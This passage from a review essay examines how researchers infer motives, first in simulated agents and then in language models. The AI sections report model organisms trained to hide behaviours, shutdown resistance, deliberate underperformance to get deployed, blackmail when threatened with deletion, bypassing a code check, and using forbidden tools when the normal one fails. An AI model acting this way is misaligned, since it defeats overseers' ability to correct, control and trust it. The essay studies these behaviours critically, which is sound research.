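The study also treated annotators' labels for the tweets as the right answers, but a test of motives needs the writers' actual goals, which nobody knows. Salemi and colleagues found that the models gave too little weight to personal causes when judging intent, which is the opposite of the bias in the restaurant example. A prompt that directs attention to the writer's goal could therefore make the usual attribution bias worse. For example, an observer that had to begin by stating the diner's goal might be even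 more likely to overlook the closed restaurant.

### When has an observer explained a decision?

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers often confuse three achievements. A model predicts a decision if it correctly says what someone will choose, and supplies a rationale if it gives a plausible reason. It explains the decision only if there is good evidence that the reason reflects what produced the choice. If an observer correctly predicts that a diner will choose Chinese food when a street is closed, and adds that the diner loves dumplings, it has made a prediction and offered a plausible rationale but has not explained the decision.

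Wang proposes four requirements for crediting a model with an explanation. Researchers should state what the model is supposed to have identified, such as a preference, a strategy or the effect of time pressure. They should rule out simpler systems that could have passed the same test. Their evidence should suit the claim, so eye movements might support a claim about attention but would be weak evidence for a claim about moral judgment. And they should limit the claim to the tasks and people they tested.

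The simpler systems mask a bias. One predicts the choice and then invents a reason. Another is shown the choice and writes a reason to fit it. A third repeats familiar psychological theories, and a fourth produces whatever explanations human judges find most convincing.

Wang applies the standard to models that predict how people choose between gambles and explain those choices by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A general dislike of risk could lead to many of the same choices. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could change the reference point, so that the same outcome counts as a loss in one version and a gain in another, and see whether choices shift as loss aversion implies. They could also test the model on artificial agents whose decision rule they wrote themselves.

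There is a serious case for giving predictive success more credit. As Wang acknowledges, prediction is a major scientific achievement in itself, and an opaque model that predicts well may be more useful than a clear theory that does not. People's explanations of their own choices are also unreliable. In experiments, they have given convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly switched. It would be odd to hold a model to a standard that human testimony cannot meet. Wang replies that psychologists do not take such testimony at face value either, but treat it as data that needs checking.

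Much of the disagreement disappears once the predictions have to hold in changed situations. An observer that correctly predicts dinners when the Japanese restaurant is open, closed or fully booked must be using the constraint in some form, even if it cannot state it. Wang counts such evidence toward an explanation, but rejects full credit for predictions made only in the original situation, where a permanently closed restaurant and a love of dumplings lead to the same dinners.

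As the first section explained, even an observer that predicts correctly in every situation may have the agent's goal exactly backward, so the tester still needs to compare the inferred reward with the one in the code.

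## Is the motive of a simulated agent really known?

Testers can compare the inferred reward with the agent's actual reward only if the agent has one in its code. Many newer simulated agents are language models, which don't choose actions using a written reward function. A tester gives a language model a motive by describing it in a prompt or by training the model on examples, but cannot be sure that the model ends up with the intended motive.

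### Three ways to give an agent a motive

Suppose a tester wants an agent that prefers Japanese food to Chinese. The oldest way is to write a reward function that gives 1 for a Japanese meal and 0 for a Chinese one, and have a program compute each action from it, as with the coded agents on grids described earlier. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that other reward functions would produce the same behavior, but the tester knows this agent's motive because the program uses only this one to choose.

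The tester can be certain of the agent's motive only by computing its actions directly from the reward. If the tester trains the agent by trial and error instead, the reward shapes what the agent learns, but the agent may learn to pursue something else. An agent that trained only on streets with the Japanese restaurant at the north end may have learned to walk north rather than to look for the restaurant.

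The second way is to tell a language model to play a diner who prefers Japanese food. The tester knows the instruction, but the model has to interpret it, and its earlier training also affects what it does. Deleting the instruction and running the scene again can show that the instruction affects the model's behavior, but not that it is the only influence.

The third way to give an agent a known goal is to train a language model on thousands of examples in which a diner chooses Japanese food. The tester knows what the examples contained and can check that the model now makes the same choice. But if the Japanese restaurant was also the more expensive one in every example, the model may have learned to choose expensive restaurants. The tester then has to infer the model's goal from its behavior, which is the same task the motive-inference system is being tested on.

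| How the agent gets its motive | What the tester knows for certain | Where the real motive could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function and computed actions | The reward behind every action | Only through a programming error |
| Instruction to play a character | The instruction | The model's reading of the role, and habits from earlier training |
| Training on examples | The examples, and how behavior changed | Whatever else the examples could have taught |
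| Nobody installs one | The situation and the behavior | There is no intended motive to compare with |

Testers accept less certainty about an agent's motive in exchange for more realistic agents. A coded agent chooses among a few moves on a grid, while a role-playing model can write emails, give reasons for its actions and stand in for a person. A trained model can do all this without an instruction that states its goal, so it is closer to the systems that companies deploy.

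### Agents told to play a character

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) had one language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play Dungeons & Dragons characters in a text-based dungeon of 100 rooms. Each character had one of four motivations: wealth, safety, speed, or wanderlust (exploring as much as possible). Each also had one of nine sets of values, called "belief systems", that combined a moral stance (good, neutral or evil) with an attitude to rules (lawful, neutral or chaotic). This gave 36 profiles. Some rooms held an object to take or leave, and most held a moral dilemma.

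Starace and Soule collected 10,338 runs of the game and trained neural networks to identify the profile behind each one. On runs kept back for testing, the networks identified the motivation 98% to 100% of the time but the belief system only 34.0% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Starace and Soule attribute the gap to behavior revealing motivation more clearly than belief. A character that wants wealth keeps picking up valuable things, but one that helps a stranger may be acting from compassion, duty, respect for a rule or a wish to keep the balance.

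The explanation is plausible, but the 34% may have other causes. Similar belief systems sometimes called for the same choice, and the scoring of the dilemmas allowed for this. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the nine belief systems fell into three groups of three and that characters in the same group always acted alike. A perfect observer would then name the right belief system 33% of the time. The real overlap was surely less regular, but without an ideal observer nobody can say how much better than 34% the networks could have done. Starace and Soule acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the behavior lacked the information or the networks failed to find it.

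The assigned profile may also describe the character's behavior poorly. In one run, a warden offered a chaotic evil character power over helpless prisoners. The character reported the abuse to higher authorities, explaining that the "desperate sobs sound urgent". Starace and Soule write that such protective behavior is widespread in their data and probably comes from Llama's safety training. An observer that called this character good would lose a point despite describing its behavior correctly.

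Starace and Soule tried to exclude such cases by keeping only runs that scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for fitting the assigned profile. The filter evidently did not work as intended, since the decision to report the warden scored 0.9. They also argue that safety training would have blurred the motivations of evil characters, yet the networks identified these as well as other characters' motivations. They further argue that it would have affected all evil characters equally, yet the networks recognized chaotic evil 59.4% of the time and neutral evil only 28.0%. But safety training could make a character kinder without reducing its interest in treasure, and it could interfere more with some evil roles than with others. Starace and Soule concede that they have not ruled out such interference.

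The near-perfect score for motivations has a different weakness, because it does not come from actions alone. Before each action, the character asked a question about the room, and the networks received these questions along with the behavior. A question such as "Can I tell what that scepter is worth from here?" reveals that the character wants wealth. The questions are probably not the whole explanation, though, since Starace and Soule report that motivations were easier to identify under all the conditions they tried.

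The most informative result comes from runs in which other language models played the same 36 profiles. Starace and Soule did not retrain the networks.

| Model playing the characters | Belief system identified | Motivation identified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 34.0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 11.4% | 64% |

When Llama 3.3-70B played the characters, the networks labeled 99% of them lawful good. A language model that judged a small sample rated this role-play among the most faithful, so Llama 3.3-70B was not playing the characters badly. But its questions averaged 40 words, compared with 14 for Llama 3.1-8B. The networks had apparently learned how one model writes when it plays a role. A tester who used only that model would have mistaken this for an ability to read motives.

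None of these figures bears on attribution bias, because Starace and Soule never varied a constraint to see whether the observer allowed for it. They raised the share of rooms with moral dilemmas from 30% to 81% during the project, but only to gather more evidence about values. The characters always had perfect information. A more relevant version would include some prisons with no higher authority to report to, so that the tester could check whether the observer still treated a character's silence as a sign of cruelty.

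Even when a model follows its instructions, the assigned goal may be only part of its motive. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct conflicts in which it could keep its goal only by doing something harmful. They first scored how important the model considered each goal and how severe it considered each harm by having it compare goals with each other and harms with each other. A weighted sum of the two scores explained more than half of the variation in how the model resolved conflicts left out of the fit. The model already had an aversion to harm before the tester assigned it a goal.

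The way they presented a conflict mattered too. A fictional story moved the model toward refusing, and having to act through a software tool moved it toward harm. When the model had to discover the facts in a simulated mailbox, it acted harmfully less often. Jaipersaud and Creager split the rate of harmful actions into two factors:

P(harm) = P(the model either does the harm or refuses) × P(harm, if it does one or the other).

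If the first factor is 0.2 and the second is 0.6, the model takes the harmful action in only 12% of runs. In another 80%, it neither does the harm nor refuses, perhaps because it never found the relevant email. An observer who saw only the 12% rate might wrongly credit the model with restraint. In the mailbox experiments, such undecided runs were the main reason the rate was low.

### Agents trained to behave in a certain way

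In AI research, a model organism is a language model that has been deliberately trained to show some behavior. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 of them for *AuditBench* (2026) to test how well an investigator can discover what a model has been trained to do. Each has one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favoring a particular country.

They installed each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed it. They also trained all the models not to admit to the behavior when asked.

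The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length and made ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had a second model write many text fragments for the target to continue.

Results varied widely around these averages. In ordinary conversation, the investigator identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but helped much less with models trained on conversations. A tester who had used only models trained on documents would have greatly overrated the investigator.

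Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that every model showed its behavior more strongly than the original Llama 3.3 70B, but this doesn't establish a motive. A model that defers to users might have learned to seek approval or to avoid arguments. It might also be playing a part, because it was trained to act as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and was prompted with that identity during the tests. The answer key lists only the behavior, so an investigator can get full marks without explaining it.

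Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that a model needs more than the intended behavior to be a valid test subject. They propose three criteria:

- **The behavior is installed.** It has to appear reliably and depend on its trigger. One of their own models has a bias toward diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis. If it gave that diagnosis just as often when the patient was not a woman, there would be no gender bias to find.
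- **General ability survives.** The model should know as much, and converse as well, as it did before the training.
- **The output looks natural.** Its written reasoning and internal activity should resemble those of the original model. One test has a judge try to tell the two models' solutions to math problems apart, and the ideal result is 50%, which is no better than guessing.

By their count, *AuditBench* reported only the first of these, but Sheshadri and colleagues say they also checked for unintended behaviors and for damage to the models' ability to follow instructions.

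The other two criteria matter because damaged models give misleading results. Wang and colleagues compared two models that showed the same behavior equally often, and found that one repeated itself endlessly in ordinary conversation. They also tested the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, on a set of 19 models. It revealed the installed behavior more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Clumsy training can therefore lead researchers to underrate a good tool, and it can also lead them to overrate a poor one if it leaves obvious traces in the model's internal activity.

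They recommend training on pairs of better and worse responses instead of examples to imitate, and then blending the trained model with the original:

W = (1 − q) · W₀ + q · W₁,

where W₀ stands for the numerical parameters of the original model, W₁ for those of the trained one, and q for a number between 0 and 1. At q = 1 the behavior is at full strength, along with any damage. Lowering q weakens both, so the tester looks for a value that keeps enough of the behavior.

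A model can meet all three criteria and still have an unknown motive. The trigger test comes closest to revealing the motive, because it shows what the behavior depends on. But the model with the arthritis bias might believe the disease is more common in women than it is, or it might be repeating a pattern of words, and either would produce the same diagnoses in the test.

### When nobody installed the motive

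Sometimes a language model does something alarming that nobody trained or told it to do. In *Model Incrimination*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) built six simulated settings in which this happens and tried to find out why, a kind of investigation they now call model forensics. Their later essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* classifies a harmful action as a mistake if the model did not realize it was causing harm, and as misalignment if the model knowingly violated the user's intent.

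They first read the reasoning that the model writes before it acts, which suggests possible explanations for its behavior. They then change the environment in ways that should alter the behavior if one explanation is right but not if another is. Since they have no known correct answer to check against, they rely on agreement between independent tests.

The best-known case of this kind began with an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous capabilities in AI. Language models solving math problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, and observers took this for self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who also worked on *Model Incrimination*, investigated and traced the behavior to conflicting instructions. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which came first. Kroiz and Singh, in a guide to designing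 such experiments, report that the resistance vanished once the instructions gave priority to the shutdown, even when the model learned that its developers would erase and replace it.

Kroiz and Singh found the same problem in their own version of a test of whether models deliberately do badly. The model reads that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50% on an arithmetic test. DeepSeek R1 could have scored close to 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. OpenAI's o3 did so in 32%. In its reasoning, R1 often quoted a sentence about wanting to determine whether it could be deployed, and concluded that the user was asking it to score low. After Kroiz and Singh removed that sentence and rewrote the documentation, the rates fell to 4% for R1 and zero for o3.

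The conclusion that confusion fully explains the low scores is a little too strong, because the rewritten documentation also moved the rule about deployment into a list of changes at the bottom of a longer file. According to a note there, the rule had been removed so that models would not see it during the evaluation, but the policy still applied. A model that wanted to be deployed might have attended less to the rule there, so the edit may have weakened the motive as well as the confusion.

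Much of Kroiz and Singh's advice is about settings that suggest the answer. In one design they rejected, the model has to describe every file in a folder and finds a note, apparently from an earlier copy of itself, with an instruction to leave out a certain file and a reason for doing so. If the model complies, nobody can tell whether it had a motive of its own or took the one in the note. They therefore ask whether the environment supplies both the bad action and a justification for it. The essay on warning shots describes a test in which models faced deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs, but in only 18% after researchers removed a one-sentence instruction to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals.

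The essay also advises testers to give the model a legitimate way to complete the task. If the task is impossible without breaking a rule, the model's behavior reveals much less about its motives.

In one of the more convincing investigations, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check for a certain kind of programming error to a library that already contained many such errors. The check blocked its work until it fixed them all. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. When the researchers described the situation as someone else's, it never recommended leaving the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task. Both results suggest a real tendency to avoid work. The researchers found no good evidence that Kimi knew the user would disapprove,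 but they do not take this as proof that it didn't, because the model may have noticed the test or failed to understand it.

Causes are harder to separate when several reasons favor the same action. Singh and Kroiz's case studies include a task in which a related model, Kimi K2.5, had to improve an email asking investors for money. The model found in the company's files that the main client, a government agency in Myanmar, was using the product to track an ethnic minority. It disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs, but never raised such concerns when the files were harmless. Removing the ethical problem while keeping the legal and financial ones cut the rate to 35%, and the rate approached zero only when the researchers removed several reasons together.

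Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden cut the rate only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed most of the other reasons, including signs that the company was misleading investors, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%. Stronger reasons had masked the country's effect, and a tester who removes one possible cause at a time can easily miss such an effect.

The model's explanations of its motives were unreliable. When it had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors every time and ethics 84% of the time, although removing the ethical problem had the largest effect. When it had to rank its motives, it put human rights first. But ethics alone cannot explain why it disclosed the facts in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% to a reporter and 11% to landlords. Singh and Kroiz infer that it was also trying to protect people who might lose money.

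A model may have no single motive to find. The essay acknowledges that one part of a model may produce a behavior while another represents it as wrong, so it defines a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain what the model does across many situations. By that definition, no explanation can be better than one that keeps predicting correctly as the situation changes. With a coded agent, the tester can also check whether the observer has the goal backward, because the goal is written down, unlike a model's.

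The essay suggests a way to test the investigators. In a simulated payment task, one model has secret instructions to send money to an address that differs from a friend's by a single letter. A second model pays the friend, and the researchers then edit its record so that the friend's address has the wrong letter throughout. Both records show the same payment, but only the first model intended to divert the money. A good investigator should incriminate the first and clear the second. The test again has known correct answers, although the guilty model is still following a prompt, which leaves its motive uncertain.

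### Varying twelve factors at once

Forensic investigations examine one action by one model in depth. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, took a broader approach in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces. Each workplace gave the model an opportunity to do something its users would not approve of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the model. The researchers varied 12 features of the situation independently and collected 628,653 samples.

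Six of the factors were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent that is pursuing a goal. Examples are whether the model has a stated goal, whether that goal conflicts with what people want, and whether the unsanctioned action would work. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to act independently. To measure the effects, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted the equation

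P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − c₂ − … − c₁₂)),

where each c is the push from one factor and b is the starting level for a given model in a given workplace. This is the same form as the model of the museum donation jar, in which situation and disposition add up. But b is not a pure measure of disposition, because it also depends on how tempting the workplace is. For this reason, among others, they study changes in the rate of bad behavior instead of the rate itself. A model that often interferes with its own shutdown might want to survive, or it might interfere with all sorts of procedures. Comparing its behavior with and without a threat to its existence helps to separate the two.

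For most models, the strategic factors accounted for 30% to 70% of what the 12 factors together explained, with an average of slightly more than half. Stated goals, goal conflicts, warnings against misaligned behavior and instructions about independence had the largest effects, while whether the action would work had only a small effect. This is some evidence that the models were not choosing actions for their results, since an agent that wants an outcome should care whether its action will work. However, Järviniemi and colleagues note that information about whether the action would work was often less prominent than the threats and conflicts, and that they do not know what the models believed about it.

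Järviniemi and colleagues also guard against an error that affects many experiments of this kind. Bad behavior was so rare in their first versions that they had to adjust the workplaces until it appeared. Suppose a tester makes such adjustments in a scenario with a threat to the model, and then removes the threat. The rate of bad behavior will probably fall even if the threat was irrelevant, because the tester kept the version in which the behavior happened to be most common. To avoid this, they made their adjustments using random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

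The drawback of the study's breadth is that its equation gives each factor one effect, whatever the other factors are. This can be misleading. In Singh and Kroiz's case, moving the client to Sweden divided the odds of disclosure by about 1.3 in the full scenario and by about 7.6 once most other reasons were gone. An equation without interactions would give a single figure between the two.

A large effect may also have an innocent cause. In one workplace, recent Claude models almost never misbehaved unless there was a goal conflict. When Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts, they found the models had failed to send an email as requested, often because they stopped to ask the user for clarification. The researchers say their work provides no direct evidence on whether models scheme, because they did not manage to state what a model believed and what outcome it was trying to bring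 about.

### Blocking the permitted path

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, varied a constraint in the strict sense by changing what the agent could do. Seven language models worked on simulated tasks in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each task came with a normal tool and a risky one that the prompt warned against. The normal tool worked at once, worked after a wait, or failed permanently. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and subject, the model used the risky tool more often when the normal one failed permanently than when it worked after a wait. Raising the stakes had no consistent effect.

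*Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by AI agents, provides similar evidence. Qi and colleagues report that blocking the honest path in that benchmark raised the rate of rule-breaking by 15.7 percentage points, while higher stakes had a much smaller effect.

Both studies limit their claims to behavior. Qi and colleagues write that they measure how models respond to conditions, not an offender's motives. An observer can still infer something from the results. Like the diner who could have gone home hungry, a model whose normal tool has failed can give up on the task, so using the risky tool is some evidence that it puts finishing the task above heeding the warning. But the evidence is weaker than if the normal tool had been working, and an observer that draws the same conclusion in both cases has ignored the constraint.

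## What do simulated agents leave out about real people?

Researchers simulate agents because they cannot run the same experiment on people. Chan and colleagues explain that an experimenter cannot choose which irrationality a participant will have, since people have a mixture of them, "some yet to be discovered". The experimenter also cannot look up a participant's reward function. Experimenters can ask people what they want, but they need a theory of how people go wrong to decide how far to trust the answers. If that theory is mistaken, the observer's conclusions can match the answer key because both contain the same mistake.

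Simulated agents have only the flaws that researchers have thought of and can write as code, and the observer often works from the same list, which limits what a good score proves. Chan and colleagues altered one part of the Bellman equation at a time, and they acknowledge that people have far more irrationalities than one paper could study. An observer that reads all of their agents correctly can handle those flaws, but no simulation can show how often people have others. Missing those other flaws could be serious, because inferring motives from a wrong model of the agent can be worse than not inferring them at all.

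### Several limits at once

Two biases in the same person can hide each other. Suppose a freelancer can take a job worth 3 now or bid for a contract that pays 10 next year, with a 40% chance of winning it. The freelancer counts next year's money at half its value but also believes the chance of winning is 80%. The contract therefore seems worth 0.8 × 10 × 0.5 = 4, the same as its true expected value, so the freelancer bids for it, as an unbiased person would.

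Now suppose the alternative is a guaranteed contract that pays 5 next year. The freelancer has no odds to exaggerate, so this contract seems worth only 2.5 to them, and they take the job worth 3. An observer that concluded from the first choice that the freelancer plans well would infer that they dislike something about the guaranteed contract. It could make this mistake even after passing separate tests on impatient agents and overconfident ones.

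Some observers consider more than one limit. Evans and colleagues built one that allowed for both false beliefs and temptation. But the number of explanations grows quickly with the number of limits. Ten limits that may each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and many of them will fit the same behavior. The studies described earlier that used human data do not test whether an observer can infer several limits in a real person, because the chess study inferred only a search budget and the people in the notched-maze study were judging simulated agents.

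### Preferences that form during the choice

Most simulated agents start with a complete reward function, whereas people often start with a few preferences and form others as they learn what is available. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) built simulated shoppers whose preferences develop more like people's. In their example, a new hiker can say what size and price of boot they want but has no view on tread depth, because they don't know it affects which ground they can safely walk on.

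If this hiker buys a boot with a shallow tread, an observer may wrongly infer that they prefer shallow treads. The mistake resembles the one about the peanut shopper, but the hiker overlooked a feature rather than a product.

Each simulated shopper has a target item, and the features of that item define its preferences. The shopper is aware of only a few of them at first. On average, a clothes shopper initially knows about 4 of 37 relevant features, and a film viewer knows fewer than 2 of 88. A language model acting as a shopping assistant can make the shopper aware of more. A question is enough for some features, such as price. The shopper has to see examples for others, such as whether a film builds slowly, and needs an explanation for technical ones, such as the type of fabric.

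In the COSHOP benchmark, the assistant talks with a shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalog and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences it has become aware of. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it received the complete preferences at the start. When it had to learn them through conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% for clothes, films or books. Some failures occurred because the assistant's report omitted or misdescribed important features, and others because the shopper had not learned enough to recognize the right item.

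Saracay and colleagues also asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten features. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. The study supports the idea that people often cannot answer a direct question about what they want, but it does not show whether the examples revealed an existing preference or created a new one.

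COSHOP fixes the target item before the conversation begins, so it assumes that the shopper's preference already exists. A real hiker might form different preferences depending on which boots an assistant showed, and an observer would then have no single goal to recover. Saracay and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated shoppers need only one suitable example or explanation to form a preference and never change their minds afterward.

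COSHOP defines preferences using records of real purchases, film ratings and books, and treats every relevant feature of the target item as something the shopper wants. But a person may buy a jacket with a detachable hood because it was the only jacket in their size. Treating the hood as a preference would build attribution bias into the answer key.

### Norms, duties and fears

A wall on a grid removes an option, while a norm, a duty or a fear usually just discourages a person from taking it, and how strongly varies from person to person. A programmer can represent this as a penalty, but a penalty is part of the reward function, so the tester has to decide whether the observer should classify it as a goal or a constraint.

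Suppose a nurse stays late on a short-staffed ward, which may be out of duty to the patients or fear of the manager. Giving a simulated agent a penalty of 2 for leaving would produce the same behavior in either case. But when the manager is away, only duty would still keep the nurse there. A realistic agent therefore needs a separate rule for each motive, including when it applies and how strong it is, and nobody knows the right values for real nurses.

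Experiments with money show how much a simple reward function can miss. *Experimental methods* (Gneezy, 2026), a critical review of the rules of experimental economics, discusses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People frequently reject unfair offers, even though doing so costs them money. An observer that assumed they wanted only money would have to treat these refusals as errors.

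Payment can even backfire. In a 2000 experiment by Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, people paid a small amount for answering IQ questions did worse than people paid nothing, although larger payments worked better than small ones. A Boltzmann agent cannot behave this way, because raising the reward for an action always makes the action more likely. The result also seems to violate the condition behind the reassuring proof by Hong and colleagues, which rules out such reversals.

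A reward can also change what people believe. Gneezy describes a study from 1997 in which residents became less willing to accept a nuclear waste site when their community was offered a large payment to host it, because they took the offer as a sign of danger. In a simulation, the programmer can raise the reward without changing the agent's beliefs.

### The reasons people give

When behavior is ambiguous, asking people why they acted may not settle the matter. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found that people's answers can be unreliable even moments after a simple choice. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked the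 participant to explain the choice.

Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% by any measure, including a later interview. They explained the swapped faces with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the faces they had chosen. Some explanations mentioned features that the chosen face lacked and the swapped one had. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

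A newer study suggests that people may notice more than they say. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs on a screen and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick and showed all the pairs again, participants picked out 84% of the swapped ones and rarely picked others. On average, their pupils also widened at swaps they had not mentioned, a sign of surprise or arousal.

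Ten of the 41 participants never objected. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the swapped picture. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are much less blind to their own choices than the earlier work implied. But their experiment made the swaps easier to detect, because participants looked at each picture for five seconds before explaining their choice and had eight chances to become suspicious. So it cannot show how many people in the original study noticed a swap and kept quiet.

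Both interpretations pose the same problem for motive inference, because the stated reason did not produce the choice. If people kept silent because they thought the experiment required it, a constraint also shaped their explanations. An observer that takes such an explanation at face value makes the same mistake as a reader who assumes that an assigned essay states its writer's opinion.

A person's false explanation of a choice may also become partly true. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes evidence that people like a rejected option more after an experimenter presents it as their choice. An interview about motives could therefore change the preference it is meant to measure.

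### Language models as substitute participants

Language models might be a better substitute for people than agents on a grid, because they are trained on a great deal of writing about norms, fears and excuses. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 in place of people. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions.

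In the Castro experiment, readers thought people who wrote pro-Castro essays were more favorable to Castro than people who wrote anti-Castro essays. This is a main effect, the overall difference that one factor makes. The gap was only half as large when the instructor had chosen the side. This is an interaction, which means that the difference one factor makes depends on another factor. The interaction shows how far readers allowed for the constraint, so a model that reproduced only the main effect would be useless for estimating human attribution bias.

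*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports a wider gap in media research. Its simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 6 of 22 interactions (27%). The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models, because interactions are also harder to reproduce with people. They require larger samples and depend more on context, so some of the original findings may have been wrong.

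The models in the study by Cui and colleagues also produced effects about two to three times as large as those in people. Where the original experiment found no effect, the models produced a statistically significant one 68% to 83% of the time. Cui and colleagues note that this could partly reflect less noise in the models' answers. That is still a problem for testing an observer, because agents that respond strongly and uniformly reveal their motives more clearly than people do.

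These models are now old, and newer ones may not be better substitutes for people. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) cites evidence that models with stronger reasoning make decisions closer to the theoretical optimum than people do. That would make them worse at imitating human limits unless someone tells them which limits to imitate.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which covers seven classic psychological experiments in 41,904 trials, reports that some effects appear only when the prompt names the experiment, which suggests that the model is recalling a published result. A single sentence about the character the model is playing can also weaken, remove or reverse an effect, so a tester who writes one may be determining the result without realizing it.

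When language models play both the agent and the observer in a test, they may also share the same mistaken picture of people. In the whistleblower study, for example, models judged the doctor's character much as people did but attributed kinder motives to the doctor. If one of these models had played the doctor and another had inferred the motive, they might have agreed with each other and both been wrong about human doctors.

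### Paying people to pursue a goal

Experimental economists have long used real people whose goals are partly known. *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976) described a method called induced value, in which the experimenter gives participants a goal by paying them according to a schedule. For example, the experimenter might pay a buyer $5 for the first token they acquire and $3 for the second. The tokens have no other use, so a buyer who wants money should pay up to $5 for the first and up to $3 for the second.

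As Smith points out, the instructions also set out each participant's rights and the rules for making decisions. The experimenter therefore knows the main constraints as well as the payments. Suppose a participant buys one token and ignores an offer of a second for $2. An observer might infer that the second token is worth less than $2 to the participant. If the rules allow only one token each, the experimenter knows this inference is wrong.

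Induced value uses real human decisions where a simulation uses a coded decision rule, so it captures any biases nobody has described yet. But it cannot replace the goals that people bring with them. Gneezy argues that the method, in its standard form, largely leaves out how payments interact with motives such as fairness, curiosity and a sense of responsibility. Many economists know this. Dan Friedman, whom Gneezy quotes, objects to the idea that experimenters believe their participants care only about money.

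The experimenter also cannot be sure what participants believe. In the dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. Gneezy notes that participants who suspect the stranger doesn't exist have no reason to be generous, so keeping the money may reflect disbelief rather than selfishness. This is one reason economists have a strong norm against deceiving participants.

### Paying for the wrong partner

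Han, Liu and Loewenstein (2022), in *Confusing Context with Character*, used paid games to measure attribution bias without knowing anyone's motives. Their 817 online participants first played the dictator game, dividing 200 cents between themselves and a stranger. The amount they gave was the measure of generosity.

Participants were then randomly assigned to games with different incentives. Cooperating always pays more than defecting in the harmony game, while defecting always pays more in the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows what a player earns in cents.

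| Player's choice | Harmony game, partner cooperates | Harmony game, partner defects | Prisoner's dilemma, partner cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Defect | 30 | 0 | 120 | 30 |

In the main version, each participant played one game, learned how someone had behaved in the other, and saw the payoffs of both games. They then chose which of these two people's gifts to receive and stated how large a bonus would persuade them to switch. Both people had decided on their gifts before the games, so neither game could have made them more generous.

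The incentives strongly affected cooperation, which was 95.2% in the harmony game and 38.9% in the prisoner's dilemma. But players were assigned to the games at random, so the two groups had given almost the same amount on average, 66.90 and 66.56 cents. Someone who allowed for the incentives should therefore not pay extra, on average, for a partner from the harmony game.

The partner's behavior was still informative. People who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma had given about 77 cents, those who defected about 60, and those who cooperated in the harmony game about 67. A sound observer would prefer the harmony partner to a defector by about 7 cents, and a cooperator from the prisoner's dilemma to the harmony partner by about 9. Because defectors were more common, these preferences nearly cancel out.

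Participants were instead willing to give up an average of 11.67 cents to receive the harmony partner's gift. Even when the prisoner's dilemma partner had cooperated, 52% chose the harmony partner. They apparently gave people credit for cooperating when it paid to do so.

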